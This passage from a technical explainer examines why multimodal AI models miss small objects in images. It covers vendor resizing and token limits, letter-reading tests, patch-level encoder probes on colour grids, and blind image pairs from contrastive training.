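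Newer models also need fewer tokens per object. Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4 both receive about 1,090 tokens per image, but Gemini 3.8 needed S = 0.76 to reach 0.9 in both recall and precision (the share of returned points that are correct), while Gemini 4 needed only 0.29. Because the number of tokens grows with the square of S, Gemini 4 needs about a seventh as many tokens for the same objects. When 34 test drawings were sent whole, the symbols received enough tokens for Gemini 3.8 in 19 drawings and for Gemini 4 in 32. This suggests that Gemini 3.8 received much of the detail it missed. However, Google doesn't publish how many pixels each token covers, so Gemini 4 may also receive more pixels in the same number of tokens.

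A larger S doesn't guarantee a better answer. When Shi and colleagues sent 14 large drawings to GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's high-resolution mode, each symbol spanned more tokens than in a version 1,600 pixels wide, but the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell from 0.89 to 0.33. GPT-5.4's recall fell by 0.60 on synthetic images that the researchers enlarged and OpenAI's service then shrank partway back. Erased detail can't explain either drop. The researchers found such reversals only when they sent OpenAI models larger images than in their standard set-up.

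### The limits that vendors set

Anthropic's *Vision*, a developer guide, confirms the image limits that researchers have used for Claude. Each token covers 28 × 28 pixels. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels on the long side, while earlier models accept up to 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels. The service shrinks larger images, which the guide warns may make text less legible, and rejects images with more than 8,000 pixels on either side.

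For most photographs, the token limit matters more than the pixel limit. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1,075 × 1,520 pixels. Both sides are below the 1,568-pixel limit, but the page would take 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, which is over the token limit, so the earlier Claude models receive it scaled down to 924 × 1,307 pixels.

OpenAI uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels. According to its guide, the default setting for GPT-6 Astra keeps an image at full size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches. The "high" setting shrinks an image to fit within 2,500 patches, the same limit as in the drawing example.

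The figures for Gemini and Qwen come from Shi and colleagues and from Vohra and Xu's *Know When to Zoom* (2026). Both teams checked the vendors' rules against the token counts the services reported for each image. The last column of the table applies the ceiling formula to the 74-pixel symbols on the large drawing.

| Service and setting | Token limit | A 4,000 × 3,000 photograph arrives as | Ceiling on S for the drawing |
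|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 4,784 | 2,212 × 1,659 | Rejected; 0.55 if the user shrinks it first |
| Earlier Claude models | 1,568 | 1,270 × 952 | Rejected; 0.32 if the user shrinks it first |
| OpenAI, default | 30,000 | 4,000 × 3,000 | Rejected; 1.38 if the user shrinks it first |
| OpenAI, high | 2,500 | 1,824 × 1,368 | 0.40 |
| Gemini, default | 1,120 | About 2,300 pixels wide (estimate) | 0.22 to 0.26 |
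| Qwen3.8-27B, one host | 16,384 | 4,000 × 3,008 | 1.02 |

The sources disagree on some details. Shi and colleagues give both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 a limit of 30,000 patches, but OpenAI's guide lists 10,000 for GPT-5.5. For Gemini, Shi and colleagues assume that every image is padded to a square, whereas Vohra and Xu found that the grid of tokens follows the image's shape, with 38 × 28 tokens for a 4:3 photograph. The range in the table covers both accounts. OpenAI's guide also omits two models that Vohra and Xu tested, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, so they measured the limits themselves and found the same 30,000 and 2,500.

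### An eye exam for models

The limits determine how many pixels of an object reach the encoder. To find out how many a model needs, Vohra and Xu built a test like an optician's letter chart. Each image shows a random five-character code in black on a small white label against a plain grey canvas. A thick red ring surrounds the label and stays visible after any shrinking, so the model has little trouble finding the code. Each character comes from a set of 22, which makes guessing all five very unlikely, and the set excludes look-alikes such as O and 0.

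They printed the codes at ten letter heights from 4 to 128 pixels, on canvases 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,000 pixels wide. They used 20 codes for each combination, or 800 images per setting. An answer counted as correct only if all five characters were right. They then fitted a curve to the share of correct answers and defined the readable size as the letter height at which the curve crosses 50%. The table gives the readable size, in pixels of the original canvas, for some of the seven models.

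| Model and setting | 1,024 wide | 2,048 wide | 4,096 wide | 8,000 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | Rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

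The smallest letters each model could read were at most 6 pixels tall on the smallest canvas. This minimum rose on the canvases that the services shrink. It stayed about level for GPT-6.1 Sol at its default setting, where OpenAI doesn't shrink images, until the service rejected the image. For Claude, the rise closely matches the amount of shrinking. The service reduces the 8,000-pixel canvas to 2,212 pixels, so the 14.4-pixel letters that Haiku can just read arrive about 4 pixels tall, close to what it needs on the smallest canvas.

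Vohra and Xu also tested the Claude models under the older, smaller limit by shrinking the images to fit it themselves. On the two largest canvases, the newer limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older one. If shrinking alone determined the readable size, that size should differ between the two limits by the same factor. It differed by a factor of 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet on the 8,000-pixel canvas, but only about 1.55 for both on the 4,096-pixel canvas.

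Vohra and Xu use the fitted curves to predict how tall letters must be for a model to read a code half the time when a user sends a whole 8K photograph (7,680 × 4,320 pixels) at default settings. They predict 11 pixels for Sonnet, 13 for Haiku and both Gemini models they tested, and about 10 for Qwen, though they consider the Qwen figure loose. OpenAI's default setting rejects the photograph because it needs 240 × 135 = 32,400 patches. The high setting accepts it, but the letters would have to be 14 to 16 pixels tall.

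At these heights, a model has an even chance of reading a clearly ringed, high-contrast code. An object in a cluttered scene will usually need more pixels. No model read any code correctly when the letters reached it at less than half that model's readable size.

### What shrinking does not explain

If shrinking were the whole explanation, the readable size in tokens received would be the same on every canvas. Vohra and Xu required the four canvases to agree within 25%, and only Haiku at both limits and GPT-6 Luna at high passed. Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol at high came close, with spreads of 25 to 40%. Some of these pass/fail results depend on a detail of the curve fitting, but Gemini and Qwen fail for more interesting reasons.

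The smallest letters Gemini 3.8 Flash could read at the high setting were 0.15 of a token tall on the smallest canvas and 0.06 on the largest. Vohra and Xu suggest that the service shrinks every large image to a fixed width, then divides the remaining pixels among a fixed number of tokens. From the readable sizes, they estimate this width at about 1,300 pixels for the low setting and 2,300 to 2,600 for high. If an image is 2,500 pixels wide and 38 tokens across, each token covers a square 66 pixels wide, compared with 27 pixels on the smallest canvas. A token from the large image would therefore cover about six times as many pixels.

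The estimate is uncertain because it depends on a readable size close to that of the smallest letters tested, and the true widths may be smaller. If it is roughly right, the token side t varies from image to image for Gemini, and two objects with the same S can reach the encoder with very different amounts of detail. The estimate also supports the test in which Gemini 3.8 found more 8-pixel symbols with more tokens, because those images were 1,024 pixels wide and even the low setting would have kept every pixel.

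Reading was much less sensitive to the number of tokens. On the smallest canvas, Flash's readable size only fell from 4.4 pixels at the low setting to 4.2 at the highest, which allows eight times as many tokens. This may be because coarse tokens do more harm when the model also has to search. A red ring marks the code, while the symbols are unmarked and mixed in with look-alikes.

Shrinking can't explain Qwen's results. The company hosting the model passes on the three smaller canvases at full size, so a 6-pixel letter stays 6 pixels and spans the same fraction of a token on each. The readable size still rose from 5.4 to 6.2 to 9.0 pixels, while the number of visual tokens grew from 768 on the smallest canvas to 12,288 on the third. The fault must lie in the encoder, the projector or the language model, and the eye exam can't determine which. One possibility is search load, the amount that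 one call has to search through and report.

### A failure of the model or of its interface?

When resizing erases a symbol's detail before the encoder sees the image, no part of the model represents the symbol, so the resulting error is a representation failure. The same network might have represented the symbol well if it had received a crop. Whether the error counts as a failure of the model therefore depends on whether "the model" includes the resize step. It does for a customer, who buys the resize and the network together and gets a wrong answer from the pair. For a researcher studying only the encoder, the error is not evidence of a fault in it.

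Researchers can separate the effects of the interface and the network by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Vohra and Xu kept the network and changed the image size limit. On the largest canvas, Sonnet needed letters 21.3 pixels high under the older Claude limit and 12.0 pixels high under the newer one, so letters between those heights had been unreadable mostly because of the interface. Shi and colleagues kept the number of tokens and changed the network, and Gemini 4 found symbols at less than half the S that Gemini 3.8 needed. A better model can therefore fix some errors that a larger image would also fix, and it makes little sense to attribute those errors to the network or the interface alone. However, no change to the network can help when erasure is complete and different objects have become identical pixels.

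There is good evidence that the limits are choices about the service rather than fixed properties of a network. An earlier edition of OpenAI's guide *Images and vision* listed a limit of 1,536 patches for GPT-5.4 mini at the high setting, and the current edition lists 2,500 for the same model name. This raises the ceiling on S by 28%. (OpenAI may have corrected the guide without changing the service, or updated the model behind the name.) Limits also vary between companies hosting the same open model. Shi and colleagues found that one host of Qwen3-VL capped images at about 2,500 tokens, while Vohra and Xu's host for the newer Qwen3.8 allowed 16,384.

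Still, the interface is only partly to blame for a low limit. Longer sequences take more computation, and some networks handle them badly, as GPT-5.6's drop on high-resolution drawings and Qwen's on large canvases suggest. Without the limit, the network could receive an object that would otherwise have been erased and still miss it.

A low benchmark score can reflect images that never reached the model as well as poor vision. Vohra and Xu sent each model 601 questions about small details in large photographs and counted a rejected photograph as a wrong answer. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 50.7% overall, but OpenAI's service had rejected 215 of the photographs before they reached the model. On the other 386, it scored 79.0%.

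Rejecting an image leaves a record, while shrinking it silently does not. Anthropic offers developers a setting that returns an error whenever its service would otherwise shrink an image. With that setting on, Claude's own resizing can't be the cause of a wrong answer about a small object, though the developer's software may still have shrunk the image before sending it.

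## Small objects inside the encoder

An object can survive resizing and still be smaller than a patch. Suppose the warning sign is 12 pixels wide when it reaches an encoder that uses 16-pixel patches. Its colour and outline are intact, so the pixels are enough to tell it from a lifebuoy. If the patch features contain no trace of the sign, the encoder lost it.

### How an encoder can lose a patch-sized object

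The sign shares a vector with everything else in its patch. A sign 12 pixels square fills 144 of the patch's 256 pixels, and quay or water fills the rest. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the first step doesn't have to lose any information, because the starting vector has more numbers than the patch has colour values. But the vector stays the same size in later layers, which also use it to store information about the rest of the scene. An object 4 pixels square fills 6% of the patch, so ordinary ripples in the water may change the vector more than the object does.

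The patch grid can also split the sign. Along each axis, the sign can start at any of 16 positions relative to the grid, and only 5 of them keep it inside one patch. A randomly placed sign therefore has a (5/16)² chance, about 10%, of falling in a single patch. It straddles two patches 43% of the time and four patches 47% of the time. In the worst case, each of four patches gets a 6 × 6 pixel corner, and the encoder has to combine the corners through attention.

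Attention brings its own difficulty, because each step adds a mixture of other patches' vectors to the sign's own. The sign's contribution is still in the sum, but later layers have to separate it from what the quay added. Large objects also have an advantage when attention gathers information from the whole image, as it does in some encoders to build the summary vector. Suppose an object covers K of 1,024 patches, and each of those K patches scores s higher than every other patch. Their combined attention weight is

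K e^s / (K e^s + 1,024 − K).

An object of 100 patches needs s = ln(924/100), or about 2.2, to get half the weight, while an object of one patch needs s = ln(1,023), or about 6.9.

An encoder can learn scores that sharp if its training rewards them, but contrastive training gives little reward for them because captions mostly describe the main subject. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, suggest this as one reason multimodal models do worse on small objects.

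There is some evidence that CLIP itself is less accurate on smaller objects. In *CIVET*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) placed a single object on a plain background and had CLIP pick the answer whose text vector best matched the image. Halving the object's width and height lowered accuracy in most cases, both for CLIP and for the four multimodal models tested. Because each image contained only one object, the test doesn't establish that CLIP favours the larger of two, and two sizes are too few to locate a threshold.

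### Grids of coloured cells

*Grid2Matrix*, the colour-grid test described earlier, lets researchers shrink the objects in steps while the image stays at 512 × 512 pixels. In a 32 × 32 grid, each cell is as wide as one 16-pixel patch, and in a 64 × 64 grid, four cells share each patch. (InternVL3.5 resizes the image to 448 × 448 pixels and uses 14-pixel patches, which gives the same arrangement.) Zhang and colleagues asked each model to transcribe the grid directly, without reasoning in text first. The table shows the percentage of cells that the models and the probes got right with three colours. Random guessing would get 33% right.

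| Grid | Cell width in patches | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL probe | Qwen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 5.3 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 98.1 | 71.2 | – | – |
| 9 × 9 | 3.6 | 65.6 | 100 | 100 | 64.8 | 40.0 | – | – |
| 12 × 12 | 2.7 | 41.5 | 100 | 100 | 35.6 | 35.0 | – | – |
| 20 × 20 | 1.6 | 33.7 | 64.4 | 84.3 | – | – | 100 | 99.9 |
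| 32 × 32 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 35.0 | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| 48 × 48 | 0.67 | – | – | – | – | – | 98.8 | 72.3 |
| 64 × 64 | 0.5 | – | – | – | – | – | 69.3 | 54.8 |

At 9 × 9, GPT-5-mini and the two open models made at least one error in every grid. At 12 × 12, GPT-5.2 transcribed 94% of grids perfectly and Gemini 3 Pro transcribed all of them perfectly, but at 20 × 20 only Gemini 3 Pro got any entirely right (47%). The last commercial row is hard to interpret. GPT-5-mini's score of zero is worse than guessing, so the researchers' software probably could not parse its answers. The test protocol also capped answers at 2,048 tokens, which allows only two per cell in a 32 × 32 grid.

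Patch size can't explain the collapse at 9 × 9, because each cell there is 57 pixels wide and contains several whole patches of pure colour. The open models make more errors toward the right and bottom of the grid, which suggests that they lose track of position while generating the answer. When the number of colours rose from three to ten, the probes performed worse, but Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on 6 × 6 grids rose from about 70% to 82%, perhaps because a varied grid offers more landmarks.

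For objects about the size of one patch, the probes are the better evidence. With one cell per patch, the Qwen probe read all 1,024 cells correctly in 96% of the grids, and the InternVL probe made no errors. With four cells per patch, both probes did much worse but stayed well above chance. With ten colours, they read 43% and 29% of the cells correctly, against 10% for guessing.

Each patch's vector probably has enough room to encode its four cells. Four cells of three colours can form 3⁴ = 81 patterns, so specifying one takes 6.3 bits, and the vector has over a thousand numbers. Part of the drop may instead come from the probe, which interpolates the 32 × 32 array of patch features to the size of the grid, then applies the same small classifier to every cell. Interpolation changes nothing for a 32 × 32 grid, but for a 64 × 64 grid, with the usual settings, each cell's vector is 9/16 its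 own patch's feature and 7/16 the features of three neighbouring patches. The classifier also gets no explicit signal about which quarter of the patch to read. A probe that took the original patch feature and output all four colours might do better, so the 64 × 64 figures are best treated as lower bounds on how accurately the colours can be recovered.

### Boundaries and blind spots

The probe's accuracy depends on how the cells line up with the patches as well as on cell size. Qwen's probe read every cell correctly in 96% of the 32 × 32 grids but only 75% of the 20 × 20 grids, even though the 20 × 20 grids have fewer, larger cells. The cells in the 20 × 20 grids don't line up with the patches, so many patches contain two or more colours.

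A 48 × 48 grid fits three cells into every two patches along each side. In each three-by-three block of cells, the four corner cells each lie within one patch and fill 44% of it. The four edge cells each cross one boundary and fill 22% of each of two patches, and the centre cell fills 11% of each of four patches. Zhang and colleagues found that the probes read a cell more accurately when it fills more of a patch, and less accurately when it touches or crosses more boundaries. This also explains why some misaligned grids, such as 65 × 65, gave better results than 64 × 64. Every cell in a 64 × 64 grid touches two patch edges, while a misaligned grid has some cells that touch none.

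Misalignment also forces the probe to interpolate between patches, so the probe may account for some of this effect. Tests of whole models don't have that problem. *Exploring Perceptual Limitations of Multimodal LLMs on Small Visual Objects* (2026), the journal version of the study by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, reports that moving an object by a few pixels can drastically reduce a model's ability to perceive it. A shift that small changes little in the image except where the patch boundaries cut the object.

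In Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes also fail on clusters of cells that stay in the same positions whatever the grid size or number of colours. Several of these clusters already exist in the SigLIP 2 encoder from which Qwen's developers started. A sign at one of these positions may be harder for the model to read than the same sign a few patches away. But the probe uses the same classifier at every position, so it could also be failing because the encoder records colour there in an unusual form that a different probe could read.

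A larger encoder doesn't always help. The 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3-VL have an encoder of 300 million parameters, and the 8B and 32B versions have one of 400 million. On 48 × 48 grids, the probe read 81.6% of cells from the smaller encoder and 72.3% from the larger one, which has four extra blind spots along the top and bottom edges. The larger encoder was optimised for 14-pixel patches and later adapted to 16, which Zhang and colleagues suspect is why it does worse. In InternVL3.5, the larger encoder does better. On 64 × 64 grids, the probe read 69.3% of cells from an encoder of 300 million parameters and 73.3% from one of 6 billion.

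### What multimodal training changes

Zhang and colleagues measured how training with a language model changes an encoder by fitting probes to three encoders before multimodal training and in the finished models.

| Encoder | 32 × 32, before and after | 48 × 48, before and after | 64 × 64, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, 400M (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 75.4% → 100% | 57.9% → 72.3% | 47.2% → 54.8% |
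| InternViT, 300M (InternVL3.5-8B) | 100% → 100% | 70.9% → 98.8% | 56.2% → 69.3% |
| InternViT, 6B (InternVL3.5-38B) | 100% → 100% | 99.97% → 100% | 68.0% → 73.3% |

Before multimodal training, the probe could read only three quarters of the cells from the SigLIP 2 encoder, even when each cell had its own patch. After training, it could read almost all of them. The researchers offer two possible reasons, which they did not test separately. Qwen3-VL uses rotary position embedding, which may preserve the layout better, and multimodal training includes documents, charts and tables, where the answer depends on small details in rows and columns. In InternVL3.5-8B, the gain at 48 × 48 is even larger, which suggests that much of the earlier loss came from what the encoder had learned to keep.

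Flat colours, however, are about the easiest thing to recover. When one cell fills a patch, all the patch's pixels have the same colour, so their average gives that colour. The *Grid2Matrix* probe learns from 8,000 labelled grids, reads at known positions and chooses among a few colours. A warning sign in a photograph also has a shape and an irregular background. In photographs tested by Michalkiewicz and colleagues, even a probe given the objects' locations failed on two thirds of the pairs. *Grid2Matrix* shows that detail the size of a patch can survive an encoder, but natural objects of that size may survive much less often.

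### Changing the size and nothing else

Small objects in ordinary photographs differ from large ones in several ways. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested seven models on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, and grouped the questions by the size of the answer in the image. Every model was less accurate on small answers, and the gap between size groups was 22 points for BLIP-2 and 9 for GPT-4V. But images with the smallest answers also contained about 15 other pieces of text on average, compared with 8 in images with the largest, and small text has fewer pixels per letter.

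*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) concludes that size causes the problem, because cropping the image to a human-marked region around the answer substantially improved accuracy for small and medium-sized answers. However, cropping also removes the surrounding text, and it can supply pixels that resizing would have discarded.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues separated these factors using synthetic images. They drew numbers of three, five or seven digits on a white background and asked five open models to read them. To vary quality alone, they drew the digits at heights from 2 to 20 pixels and enlarged them all to the same final size. In all five models, accuracy rose steeply between original heights of 4 and 8 pixels and then levelled off. People also find digits below about 8 pixels hard to read, so this threshold probably reflects how much information the pixels contain.

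One experiment varied size alone by enlarging 8-pixel digits by up to 5.5 times. The enlarged digits contain no additional detail but cover more patches. Most of the models read them better, and the benefit was greater for longer numbers. Since the small digits held the same information, the models must have failed to use some of it. This is good evidence that information is lost somewhere after the pixel input, though testing the models' answers can't show whether the loss occurs in the encoder or later.

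Qwen-VL-Chat was the exception, as it read the small digits about as well as the large ones. Its developers had trained it on 25 million examples of text reading, including synthetic text in many fonts. LLaVA-1.5 was also fairly insensitive to size. Both models date from 2023, but Qwen-VL-Chat's result suggests that a model with enough training on text can read digits that cover few patches.

Extra digits elsewhere in the image also reduced accuracy, as did some positions. Position affects larger objects as well. Rizzoli and colleagues moved a single shape through all 81 cells of a 9 × 9 grid, each about 75 pixels wide. LLaVA-NeXT 13B named the shape correctly 83% of the time in one top corner and almost always in the lower part of the image. Its accuracy at telling matte from glossy surfaces ranged from 81% near the centre to 45% toward the corners.

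### The rotation test

*Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025) attributes failures on fine detail to the patch size. Kanade and Ganu showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet two squares side by side and asked whether the right one was rotated relative to the left one. The squares were 7 to 112 pixels wide, and the rotation was between 0 and 4 degrees. Claude detected a 1-degree rotation in squares at least 56 pixels wide, but not in smaller ones. Kanade and Ganu assumed a patch width of 14 pixels and concluded that an object must be about four patches wide for a model to detect so small a rotation.

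The same results fit a simpler explanation. Rotating a square of side D by a small angle θ, in radians, moves each corner by about Dθ/√2. The table gives Claude's accuracy, with corner movement in pixels in brackets.

| Square side | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 pixels | 0% (0.09) | 0% (0.17) | 0% (0.26) | 0% (0.35) |
| 14 pixels | 0% (0.17) | 0% (0.35) | 0% (0.52) | 67% (0.69) |
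| 28 pixels | 0% (0.35) | 67% (0.69) | 100% (1.04) | 100% (1.38) |
| 56 pixels | 100% (0.69) | 100% (1.38) | 100% (2.07) | 100% (2.76) |
| 112 pixels | 100% (1.38) | 100% (2.76) | 100% (4.15) | 100% (5.53) |

Claude failed whenever the corners moved by 0.52 pixels or less, and had at least some success whenever they moved by 0.69 pixels or more. The threshold is the same for squares narrower than a patch and squares several patches wide, so pixel resolution alone accounts for the pattern. Claude answered every question about unrotated squares correctly, but a model that always answers "no" would do the same.

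A second test, in which Claude counted between two and eight rectangles, fits the patch explanation better. Claude almost always failed when the rectangles were about 7 pixels long and was usually right once they were about 30 pixels long. Neither patches nor pixels can explain why it also failed completely on a few sets of larger rectangles, such as seven or eight of the largest size. Anthropic doesn't publish its encoder's patch size, and neither test examined any internal vectors.

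### A benchmark of small objects

*Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger test, with 18,204 multiple-choice questions about 3,034 driving, aerial and underwater images. Models must count, name or locate small objects. People scored 82.5%, and guessing would score 25%. The best of the 15 models tested, GPT-5.2, scored 59.0%, and InternVL3.5-14B scored 58.7%.

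The gap is large, but it doesn't measure loss at patch scale. The benchmark counts an object as small if its area is at most 1,024 pixels, so a small object can be 32 × 32 pixels and cover four 16-pixel patches. Some of the images are over 4,000 pixels wide, and a service may shrink them before the encoder runs, leaving the objects well below their original size.

Some scores are also hard to attribute to the encoder. In the driving images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose the right location for 87% of objects, while the newer and larger Qwen3-VL-8B chose it for 25%, no better than guessing. The two models use different coordinate conventions, which may explain more of this difference than their encoders do.

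The human score is uncertain. People's scores on each task are all multiples of 1/21 for driving images, 1/25 for aerial images and 1/7 for underwater images, which suggests that they answered only about 50 questions per task. They scored 43% on counting objects underwater, while GPT-5.2 scored 60%.

### Patch size as a soft limit

An encoder can represent colour in areas smaller than a patch, so patch size is not a hard limit for colour. In the 48 × 48 grids, each cell was two thirds of a patch wide, and the InternVL probe recovered the colours of nearly all of them.

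Vohra and Xu's eye exam provides stronger evidence because it tests finer shapes. On the smallest canvas, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read half of the codes when the letters were 4.2 pixels tall. At that height, a five-character code is roughly 20 pixels wide, so it can fit inside the 28 × 28 pixels that one of Claude's visual tokens covers. Identifying one of 22⁵ possible codes takes about 22 bits, over three times as many as the colours of four cells in a three-colour grid. The encoder and projector must have preserved at least that much detail from the area of one token, or of a few tokens if the code crossed a boundary.

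Still, patch size matters. Enlarging digits without adding detail helped most of the older models, and the probes read cells less accurately when several shared a patch or a patch boundary cut through them. Patch size therefore sets a limit, but training can shift it. But developers specifically train these encoders to read text. Most captions don't mention an equally small warning sign in a cluttered harbour, so training does much less to make the encoder represent it, and a researcher can't tell from the sign's size alone whether the patch features contain it.

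## Different objects that the encoder cannot tell apart

Suppose the warning sign fills half of the harbour photograph and its arrow points left. A second photograph is the same except that the arrow points right. The sign covers hundreds of patches in both, so neither resizing nor patch size should hide the arrow. The encoder may still give the two photographs nearly the same embedding, even though people can see the difference. Two such images are called a blind pair.

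How much a blind pair matters depends on which vectors researchers compare and how similar those vectors are. If every patch feature were identical for the two photographs, no later layer could tell the arrows apart, because it would receive the same input both times. But vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95, the threshold in the best-known study of blind pairs, still differ. If both have length 1, they are √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32 apart, almost a third of their length. A later layer can use that difference if it has learned to detect the direction in which the vectors differ.

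### What the contrastive loss rewards

Contrastive training often gives an encoder no reason to separate the two arrows. Take a batch of n images with captions. Let u_i be the embedding of image i and v_j the embedding of caption j, all scaled to length 1, and let s_ij = u_i · v_j be their similarity. CLIP's loss is

L = −(1/2n) Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ) + log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji/τ) ) ],

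where τ is a small positive number that training adjusts. The first logarithm rises when image i is closer to its own caption than to the other captions. The second rises when caption i is closer to its own image than to the other images.

Suppose the batch is the two harbour photographs, both with the caption "a warning sign on a quay". The two captions have the same vector, so each image is equally close to both, and the first logarithm is log ½ whatever the encoder does. If the images are also equally close to the caption, the second logarithm is log ½ too, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. This is the lowest loss any image vectors can give, and identical vectors reach it. If one photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to the caption and the other 0.20, the loss rises to 2.85 (with τ = 0.01). The encoder can record the arrow without raising the loss only in directions that don't affect the similarity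 to the caption.

If the captions mention which way the arrow points, identical image vectors still give a loss of at least 0.69, but the loss falls to 0.00005 if each image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 to the other. Because the captions distinguish the arrows, the encoder can reduce the loss by distinguishing them too.

Real batches are much larger and mostly contain unrelated images. Even when a caption mentions the arrow, the words "warning sign" are usually enough to pick out the photograph among pictures of cakes and football matches, so encoding the arrow helps only if the batch contains another sign. Encoding rare objects helps even less, because captions seldom name them. SigLIP scores each image–caption combination separately, but its loss also depends on the images only through their similarity to captions.

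### From blind pairs to wrong answers

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, traced elementary errors of multimodal models to blind pairs in CLIP. Their argument runs as follows:

- If two visibly different images have nearly the same CLIP embedding, CLIP has encoded at least one of them ambiguously.
- DINOv2 keeps more visual detail than CLIP, so a low similarity between two DINOv2 embeddings indicates a visible difference.
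- A multimodal model built on CLIP inherits the ambiguity and answers questions about the difference wrongly.
- Multimodal models do worst on the kinds of detail that CLIP does worst on, which suggests that CLIP is the bottleneck.

The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 and a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6. They inspected the pairs and wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets a pair right only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing between two options yields 25%.

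People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, which confirms that the differences are easy to see. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, got 38.7% of the pairs right, and LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7%. Only GPT-4V and Google's Gemini did better than guessing. A model that can't distinguish the two images gives the same answer for both, so it is right once and gets no credit for the pair. Such a model would be expected to score below 25%.

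The researchers also swapped the order of the answer options and changed their labels, and GPT-4V's score stayed between 37% and 40%. They took this as evidence that the vision encoder was at fault. The result shows that the question's format matters little, but a language model that failed to use good visual tokens would produce the same result.

The correlations are also limited evidence that multimodal models inherit CLIP's failures. The researchers sorted the questions into nine kinds, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and compared CLIP's accuracy on each kind with that of each multimodal model. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, two open models with CLIP-type encoders. But it was also 0.79 for Google's Bard and 0.72 for Gemini, whose encoders were not public, and only 0.31 for GPT-4V. With nine data points, a correlation of 0.71 is compatible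 with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. Some kinds of question may also be hard for any vision system, which would produce a correlation even if the models inherited nothing from CLIP.

The evidence on CLIP itself is stronger. On a companion test with 15 pairs for each of nine kinds, ten CLIP-type models matched images to captions correctly for 19 to 39% of pairs. Larger models and more training data helped with colour and object state, but the other seven kinds remained difficult.

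### MMVP scores since then

Genpei Zhang reports newer MMVP scores for six open models, with each question scored separately, so guessing yields 50%. The scores range from 51% for Idefics3-8B to 75% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with Qwen3-VL-8B at 63%. They exclude answers that Zhang's software could not parse. Even if all of those answers were wrong, Qwen2.5-VL-32B must have answered both questions correctly for at least 46% of the pairs, which is more than GPT-4V did in 2023 but far below the human level.

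MMVP contains the image pairs that one CLIP encoder confused, so a current model's score on it is little help in identifying that model's own blind pairs. A model with a different encoder could answer every question correctly and still have blind pairs that aren't in the benchmark. Finding them requires a new search through that encoder's embeddings, which outsiders can't run on a commercial model.

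### Pooled vectors and patch features

The search for blind pairs compared one pooled vector per image, but LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 patch features, which may differ even when the pooled vectors are nearly identical. Li, Koh and Du (2024) raise and test this objection in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*. They compare CLIP with multimodal models that use the same encoder with frozen weights, so any advantage the multimodal models have must come from how they use the encoder's output.

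Most of the tests use What'sUp, a set of photographs in which only the arrangement of two objects changes, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model matched both images to the right captions, compared with 25% for guessing.

| Test | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaMA-3-V-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, set A | 1.9 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| Left or right, set B | 10.8 | 97.1 | 100 |
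| On or under | 23.3 | 52.4 | 64.1 |
| In front or behind | 7.8 | 52.9 | 47.1 |
| MMVP | 14.0 | 36.0 | 50.0 |

On the left/right pairs in set A, CLIP matched 49% of single images correctly but only 1.9% of pairs, so it must have chosen the same caption for both images in about 94% of pairs, as if it could not tell them apart. LLaVA-1.5, which gets information about the layout only from the patch features, got 93% of the same pairs right. Those features must therefore contain the layout, and CLIP's matching method must fail to extract it.

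The result for MMVP is less clear. LLaMA-3-V-8B got half of the pairs right. If it guessed at random whenever it could not distinguish the images, it distinguished about a third of the pairs, so the encoder preserved the difference in at least those. For the rest, the difference may be missing from the patch features or present but unused. (LLaVA-1.5 scores higher here than in the original study, which used a larger version of the model but scored its written answers instead of the probability of "yes" for each caption.)

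Li and colleagues also trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the pooled vector. It answered 8.7% of the left–right pairs in set A correctly, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way on all the patch features. One vector can hold far less information than 576, which may explain part of this gap.

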